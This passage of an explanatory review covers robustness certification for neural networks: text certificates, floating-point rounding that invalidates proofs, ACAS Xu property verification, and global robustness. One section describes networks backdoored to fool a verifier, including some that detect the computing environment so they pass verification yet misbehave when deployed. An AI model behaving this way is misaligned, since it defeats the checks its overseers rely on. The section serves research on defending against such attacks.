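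Isolated failures can be found everywhere among prompts too. For example, a classifier might number its tokens from 0 to 99,999 and fail whenever the 100 numbers in a prompt add up to a multiple of 100,000. Changing one token of a failing prompt always produces a prompt that doesn't fail, so any two failures differ in at least two tokens. In every other prompt, each position has exactly one replacement token that produces a failure. Each of these prompts therefore has 100 failures among the roughly 10 million prompts that differ from it by one token, and a sound check that allows one swap cannot certify any prompt.

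Researchers measure distances between texts in several ways. *CluCERT* (2025) counts changed tokens, as above. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts the characters that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. This edit distance is symmetric, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out, so a text lies in the ball around a failure exactly when the failure lies in the ball around the text. If an attacker may insert but not delete, the distance is not symmetric, and the covering radius must count edits from the input to the failure.

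The assumption that the true label stays constant is much less safe for text than for images. Changing "good" to "bad" in a review swaps only one word but reverses the meaning. Many certificates for text therefore allow only synonyms. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) lets every word in a text change at once, each to one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding, which represents words as points and tends to place similar words close together. If each of 100 words can stay the same or change to one of eight neighbours, the certificate has to cover 9^100 texts, or about 10^95.

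Their training method limits both the slope of the network's outputs and how fast that slope changes. On a text-classification dataset from Yahoo, it reached a certified accuracy of 90.7%, about 23.4% above an earlier method that limited only the slope. Certificates of this kind cover only synonyms on the list of substitutes, and Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that defenders often can't know which synonyms an attacker will use.

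*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies against insertions, deletions and substitutions of any tokens. It adapts randomized smoothing by deleting tokens at random and taking a vote over the shortened texts. Two texts that are a few edits apart share many shortened versions, which limits how much the vote can differ between them. Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their tokens without changing the answer, so the method adjusts the deletion rate to the length.

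This increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. For the 100-token prompt above, that gain corresponds to only about five more swaps, because each further swap multiplies the number of reachable prompts by a few million. As with images, the guarantee covers the vote, not the original classifier.

### Rounding can create failures

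Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Rounding normally changes the result of an addition or multiplication by at most a fraction u = 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. These errors accumulate over long sums. *TAO* (2025) gives the standard bound for adding n numbers one after another:

error ≤ γ (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

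γ is about 0.00018 for 3,072 terms. This is a worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. But the bound depends on the sizes of the terms rather than their total, so if large positive and negative terms cancel, the error can be larger than the result.

The order of the additions also matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53, because each 1 is lost to rounding, whereas (1 + 1) + 2^53 gives exactly 2^53 + 2. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) uses this example to show why a network can give different scores on different hardware. A CPU and a GPU may add the same numbers in different orders.

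Rounding can produce an isolated failure even in a very simple classifier. The activation function SoftSign computes x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes decreases, giving 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029.

Suppose a classifier answers 1 when SoftSign of its input is at least 0.9375, and the right answer is 1 for every input of 15 or more. A verifier that reasons about real numbers correctly proves that the classifier makes no mistakes between 15 and 16 in exact arithmetic. But when the program runs in 32-bit arithmetic, it is wrong at 15.0000029 because rounding puts SoftSign below 0.9375. At the next 32-bit number on either side, SoftSign rounds to exactly 0.9375 and the program is right.

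Trained networks show similar irregularities. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one input value of an image by up to a millionth. The computed scores jumped erratically, although every ReLU stayed on or off as before, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly. When the top scores are nearly tied, the answer may therefore flip back and forth between neighbouring inputs. The earlier argument that each linear piece contributes only a few isolated failures assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not apply to the network as it actually runs.

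### How often do real-number proofs turn out false?

Jia and Rinard looked for false proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two networks trained to be robust. For each of 64 images, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched the ball for an image that the running network classified differently. They repeated this for five ways of computing the same convolutions and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases.

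| How the convolutions run | False proofs on MNIST, out of 32 | False proofs on CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd (faster, with larger rounding errors) | 7 | 25 |

The researchers chose the brightness to leave almost no margin, so these are not failure rates for ordinary images. Looser verifiers have some protection against such cases. For example, CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the adjusted ones.

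Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built an MNIST network with a hidden backdoor that a small change to one corner pixel activates. The change is within the l∞ radius of 0.1 that they checked, so every image had a misclassified input within that radius. MIPVerify reported such inputs for only 4.38% of images, the same as for the network without the backdoor. The difference arose because rounding switched an entire part of the network on or off, not because of near-ties.

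Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification defends against this attack. The original network's accuracy stayed the same. The backdoor stopped working in about half of cases. When it still worked, verification exposed it on 76% to 98% of test images, depending on the size of the changes. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

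In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues built backdoored networks that are triggered by the computing environment instead of the input. These networks detect the numerical precision or the order of summation, so they can behave well on the verifier's machine and badly when deployed.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough to be safe from rounding errors. The certifier tested has a machine-checked correctness proof and computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray found false certificates for all three image networks tested, but only at l2 radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6.

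The more practical test used ordinary test images at the usual radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for the clothing images of Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10) and searched only among 8-bit images. It found no false certificates for any of the three networks. Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors much larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same search then found 24 false certificates on MNIST (0.25% of those issued), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). Because the search can miss counterexamples, these counts are minimums, and finding no false certificates for the unaltered networks does not prove that there are none.

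Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate many certificates for ordinary test images if the network comes from a trusted source and runs in 32-bit arithmetic. It is a serious problem when an untrusted party supplies the weights, and it could matter more at lower precision. Murray found false certificates at radii up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What verifiers do about rounding

Most verifiers do not account for digital arithmetic. Murray writes that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and several other leading tools assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. The certified accuracies in the last competition therefore rest on proofs about an idealised network.

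Outward rounding keeps rounding errors from invalidating a verifier's own calculations. Whenever the verifier computes an interval, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Zhou and colleagues use outward rounding, with as many digits as needed, to compute guaranteed upper bounds on Lipschitz constants, but they describe their method as too slow for large networks. Outward rounding alone does not guarantee how the network behaves when it runs, because the network also makes rounding errors.

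Jia and Rinard warn that checking a slightly larger ball guarantees nothing either. If robustness is proved at 0.1 and claimed only at 0.09999, for example, nobody has shown that the rounding errors are small enough for the extra distance to cover them.

Murray's solution is to bound those errors. The running network has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method keeps the constant L of the exact network, taken here for the margin itself, and passes an input only if

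margin > Lε + E,

where E bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the centre and everywhere else in the ball. The check also has to show that no number becomes too large for the format. A more expensive version runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well and uses the results to tighten E. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that implements it does not.

The new check rejects every known false certificate from the earlier tests. The table shows the share of test inputs it certifies in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

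| Dataset | Assuming real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only about one point, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. The bound on rounding errors grows with the size of the inputs, while the margin needed for the ball grows with ε. The largest input length that the bound allows for is 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST. Many of the lost certificates may still hold for the running network.

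The check loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Manino and colleagues note that specialised hardware often favours 16-bit or even 8-bit formats, so the check does not yet cover many networks in use.

ERAN, an older tool that also allows for rounding in the network, loses more certified accuracy than Murray's method. On CIFAR-10, ERAN's certified accuracy falls from 41.26% in real arithmetic to 3.00% in 32-bit arithmetic, even in a setting that undercounts the rounding errors. Murray's method falls from 35.95% to 27.52%. Because the two tools check different regions, and ERAN's are smaller, comparing the drops is more informative than comparing the accuracies themselves.

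Another approach is to verify the program code with tools that follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. A tool that models every bit can still have bugs, and these tools rarely handled more than one network layer at a time.

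Even a perfect model of floating-point arithmetic covers only the order of operations it assumes. In February 2026, Szász reported two verifiers that allow for every possible order of addition and can bound the effect of the environment-dependent backdoors. The results were still being prepared for publication.

Networks can also avoid the problem by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, as Jia and Rinard suggest. The program can then remove small errors by rounding each result to the nearest allowed value. Binarized networks take this furthest, allowing only two values for each weight and activation. Verifiers for them can be both sound and complete for the network that actually runs, although in 2020 researchers knew much less about training such networks to be robust.

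## How far do checks at test inputs reach?

A passed check gives no information about inputs outside its ball. To make a claim about every input, we would have to cover the whole space with balls or prove something about the space directly. Checks at a random sample of inputs support a weaker claim, about most of the inputs that a classifier is likely to receive.

### Covering the space with balls

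Finitely many balls of a fixed radius can cover any bounded space, but the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. An l∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a cube with sides of length 16/255. Sixteen intervals of that length cover the range from 0 to 1, so 16^d balls cover the unit cube in d dimensions.

Fewer than 16^d balls would not be enough. There are 16^d points whose coordinates are all multiples of 17/255, since each coordinate can take 16 values. Any two of these points differ by at least 17/255 in some coordinate, so no ball contains both, and each point needs its own ball.

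Covering the cube of possible inputs takes about a million balls when each input has five values, but about 10^3699 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. The balls around 10,000 test images fill less than one part in 10^3689 of the CIFAR-10 cube.

Even with unlimited computing power, checks on finitely many closed balls that cover the cube could not all pass unless the classifier gave the same answer everywhere. If the answer is constant on each ball, the inputs that receive any given answer form a closed set. There are finitely many of these sets and they don't overlap, so only one can be nonempty, because the cube is connected. A useful proof about a whole region therefore has to allow the answer to change within it.

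### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has few enough inputs for this kind of proof. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 GB. To save memory, its developers trained 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

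In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out that earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out errors between the tested points. They wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy, each covering a whole region of inputs, and tried to prove them. The 2026 verification competition used the same properties and applied the first four to all 45 networks. The table shows how many networks satisfied or violated each property.

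| Property | Requirement | Result in 2017 | Time in 2017 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours | 45 proved |
| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours | 6 proved, 39 violated |
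| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the answer is never "clear of conflict" | 84 proved | 11 hours | 84 proved, 6 violated |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the answer is "strong right" | Proved | 5 hours | Proved |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Unfinished | – | Violated |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the answer is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated | 11 hours | Violated |
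| 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent in three other regions | All proved | 83 hours | All proved |

(The competition numbers its 186 queries without naming the properties. The last column assumes that they follow the order of the properties, which fits the counts.)

The 2017 results took about ten days of computing, not counting the unfinished cases. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per query. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, took about three minutes in total for property 1 on all 45 networks. It took 8 seconds on property 6, which had taken 50 hours in 2017, and 1.5 seconds to find a counterexample to property 7, which the 2017 tool never settled. Newer hardware accounts for some of the difference.

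A network can violate a property without being faulty. Katz and colleagues accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, which Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix.

The ten properties cover only part of the input space. A newer set of problems in the competition requires a safety property to hold throughout a bounded space of states, for control tasks with two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

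*Safety nets* extend this approach to all of ACAS Xu's inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the designers divide the input space into boxes along the grid of the lookup table. For each box, a verifier checks whether every answer the network can give in that box is consistent with the table. The system stores the table's entries for boxes that do not pass this check and uses the network for all other inputs. The combined system therefore agrees with the table on every input. The original designers did not disclose the details needed to reproduce their results.

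The lookup table also defines the right answer at every input, whereas image classifiers have no such definition. A verifier can therefore compare the network with the table directly, without assuming that the true label stays constant near a test input. This comparison doesn't show whether following the table's advice always prevents collisions.

### What a random test set supports

For images, a random sample can support a statistical claim without covering the space. Suppose the test inputs are drawn independently at random from the population of inputs the classifier will receive in use, and let p be the share of that population with a failure within ε. The probability that N sound checks all pass is at most (1 − p)^N, so the earlier 3/N rule for samples inside one ball also applies to whole balls. If 10,000 checks all pass, then p is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

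This works for isolated failures too. A random input is almost never a failure itself, but the ball around it may well contain one, and a sound check can't pass a ball that contains a failure.

Real image classifiers fail some of these checks. The best CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table of certified accuracies passed 66.04% of 10,000 checks at radius 2/255. With the usual margin of error, about 0.9 percentage points for this sample, its certified accuracy on the population the test set was drawn from would be between 65.1% and 67.0%.

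These figures are valid only if nobody used the test inputs to choose the network, but Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers often do. A bound on p also doesn't identify which inputs have failures nearby. If a system handles a million inputs a day, 0.03% of them is 300. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million passes.

### Changed populations and chosen inputs

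The bound applies to the population the test inputs came from. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 is taken at night, and every night photograph has a failure within ε. A random test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including no night photographs, so all the checks could easily pass. If the classifier is used in a camera that takes a fifth of its pictures at night, a fifth of its inputs will have a failure within ε.

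If no kind of input becomes more than K times as common, p grows by at most a factor of K. With K = 10, the 0.03% bound becomes 0.3%. Night photographs became 2,000 times as common in the example, so the bound there is 60%, which is of little use. There is no bound for inputs that never occurred in the old population.

How much the bound helps against an attacker depends on what the attacker controls. If the original input is drawn at random and the attacker can only change it by up to ε, the attack succeeds at most 0.03% of the time, as long as the classifier is right on the original and the true label doesn't change. An attacker who can choose the original input can search for one of the inputs in that 0.03% and use it every time. This makes those inputs far more common, so K from the previous paragraph has no useful limit.

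Izza and Marques-Silva trace this difference to assumptions about which inputs matter. Formal methods often treat every point in the input space as possible, or exclude some points by explicit rules. Machine learning usually assumes a distribution of inputs. Methods that sample from that distribution can offer probabilistic guarantees but not absolute ones.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

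Most points in the image cube look like noise, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that covering even the neighbourhood of realistic images is hard. They treat the data as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. Many directions then lead off the surface, and a classifier can be right everywhere on it but wrong just beside it. They prove that adversarial training in balls around the data needs a very large number of samples.

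A simple case shows why balls reach so little of the neighbourhood. Suppose the data lie on a straight line segment of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions. Place l2 balls of radius δ along it with their centres 2δ apart, so that together they cover the whole segment. If V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, then:

- each ball has volume V_d δ^d, and there are about 1/(2δ) of them;
- the set of all points within δ of the segment has volume at least V_(d−1) δ^(d−1);
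- the balls therefore fill at most V_d / (2V_(d−1)) of that set, which is about ½√(2π/d), or 2.3%.

In high dimensions, nearly all points within δ of the segment are almost exactly δ away from it. Each ball extends that far from the segment only right beside its centre, so the balls leave large gaps between them.

The problem gets much worse as the surface's dimension increases. For a flat ten-dimensional cube of data, a square grid of balls just dense enough to cover the data fills at most about four parts in a trillion of the data's neighbourhood. Salvatore and colleagues measured an effective dimension of roughly ten for natural images of one CIFAR-10 class, though real data are not flat.

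A pass still gives some protection to untested inputs nearby. If a check passes at x′ with radius r, the answer is constant in the ball of radius r − ‖x − x′‖ around any x closer to x′ than r. If every point on the surface were within 0.125 of a test input, passes at radius 0.25 would guarantee a radius of 0.125 everywhere on the surface. For a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a square grid that achieves this has about 10^11 points.

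Random sampling still bounds the share of realistic inputs with a failure nearby, even if the tested balls fill almost none of the neighbourhood.

Researchers disagree about whether the failures that matter lie on the data surface or off it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple artificial dataset. It proves a bound that relates any classifier's error rate to the average distance from a data point to the nearest error, and finds that trained networks come close to this bound. On this account, nearby failures result from ordinary test errors.

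*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) replies that adversarial examples exist even when a classifier is right everywhere on the surface. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of surface. In the first, the data lie on two 499-dimensional spheres in 500 dimensions, so only one direction leads off the surface at any point. The second is about surfaces with many such directions. A labelled test set can reveal errors on the surface but not beside it, whereas a sound check at a point on the surface covers both kinds of error within its radius.

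Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training example, can avoid the problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give conditions on how densely the samples must cover the surface for these classifiers to be robust. Training in balls can also produce a robust classifier, but it needs denser samples.

### No single radius works everywhere

Global robustness requires the check to pass at every input with the same radius ε, which would remove the need for test inputs. No classifier that gives more than one answer on a cube can satisfy this requirement. Any two inputs with different answers can be joined by a straight line of points spaced less than ε apart. The answer must change between some pair of neighbouring points, so the check fails at both.

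The same is true for digital images. We can turn any image into one that gets a different answer by changing one colour value by one brightness step at a time, and at least one of those steps must change the answer. Global robustness is therefore impossible at any l∞ radius of 1/255 or more.

The largest radius at which an input can pass a local robustness check shrinks to zero as the input approaches a decision boundary. This happens even with a perfect classifier, whose boundaries are in the right places.

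Katz and colleagues tried a different definition, which requires only that each score change by no more than a set amount between nearby inputs. Their verifier checks this by comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and it can't restrict the search to a small region. It succeeded only on small networks. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small change in the scores can still change the class.

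### Abstaining near boundaries

Leino and colleagues (2021) let the classifier abstain. Two inputs within ε of each other must then get the same answer unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them.

A Lipschitz certificate can enforce local robustness at every input in the space. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the classifier answers only when the margin is greater than Lε. Then whenever it answers at x, the same class has the highest score throughout the ball of radius ε around x, so any input in that ball gets either the same answer or an abstention. The guarantee requires only a valid L.

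The one-number classifier from the start illustrates the drawback. Its output changes at about x = 0.69, and its margin changes by 0.932 per unit of distance. With ε = 0.1, it outputs 0 below about 0.59, outputs 1 above about 0.79, and abstains in between, including at 0.7, one of its own training points. If L is much too large, as it often is for deep networks with ordinary training, a classifier may abstain on almost every input.

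As with a local certificate, the guaranteed answers may still be wrong.

### Requiring robustness only for confident answers

The other approach uses the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, compare two versions for a confidence threshold τ:

- **Asymmetric:** if the network's confidence at x is above τ, every input within ε of x gets the same answer.
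- **Symmetric:** if the confidence at both x and x′ is above τ, and they are within ε of each other, they get the same answer.

The symmetric property suits a system that rejects uncertain answers or sends them to a person. Suppose a classifier takes one number x, scores class A as x and class B as 0, and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax. It is more than 75% confident in A when x is above about 1.1, and in B when x is below about −1.1. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric property holds because the two confident regions are about 2.2 apart. The asymmetric property fails because an input just above 1.1 is within 1.5 of −0.39, where the classifier answers B.

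To prove either property, a verifier has to consider all pairs of nearby inputs. Treating the two inputs as independent would lose the fact that they are close. Athavale and colleagues instead write them with a shared part and two small separate parts. For inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the pair is

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. This gives exactly the pairs of inputs that lie between 0 and 1 and are at most 0.1 apart.

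A set of points written this way, as a centre plus multiples of fixed directions, is called a zonotope. The verifier, TwoSafe, carries one zonotope for each input through the network, and a third to bound the difference between them. Each ReLU that might be on or off adds a direction to account for the approximation error. TwoSafe then checks whether the final bounds allow the two inputs to get different answers with enough confidence. If they do, it looks for a real counterexample or splits the range of a, b or c and tries again. Cutting the input space in two instead would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

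The earlier tool handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units. The table shows some of TwoSafe's results with a two-hour time limit. A time on its own means TwoSafe proved the property.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε (l∞) | Confidence threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | No result | 58 s |
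| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | No result | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 99% | 182 s | 146 s |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | No result | 11 s |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 60% | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 s |

The activity network takes 561 sensor readings, each between −1 and 1. Covering that space would take 10^1683 balls of radius 0.001, but TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for the whole space in 1.4 seconds without splitting it. So having many inputs doesn't necessarily make a global proof impractical, although this network is small and its training method is known to make verification easier.

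The ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks. It covers only a box in which three of the five scaled inputs vary by at most 0.08. TwoSafe also found no input in that box where the network's confidence exceeded the threshold. If there are none, both properties hold trivially. TwoSafe did find such inputs for the other three networks.

If a network's scores are continuous and the true label is locally constant, an isolated failure occurs at an exact tie between scores, so the network's confidence there is at most 50%. The symmetric property therefore allows isolated failures anywhere, but a system that rejects answers below the threshold would never act on them. The asymmetric property rules them out within ε of every input, tested or not, that the network classifies confidently and correctly, if the true label doesn't change over that distance. Neither property rules out a large region where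 the network is confidently wrong.
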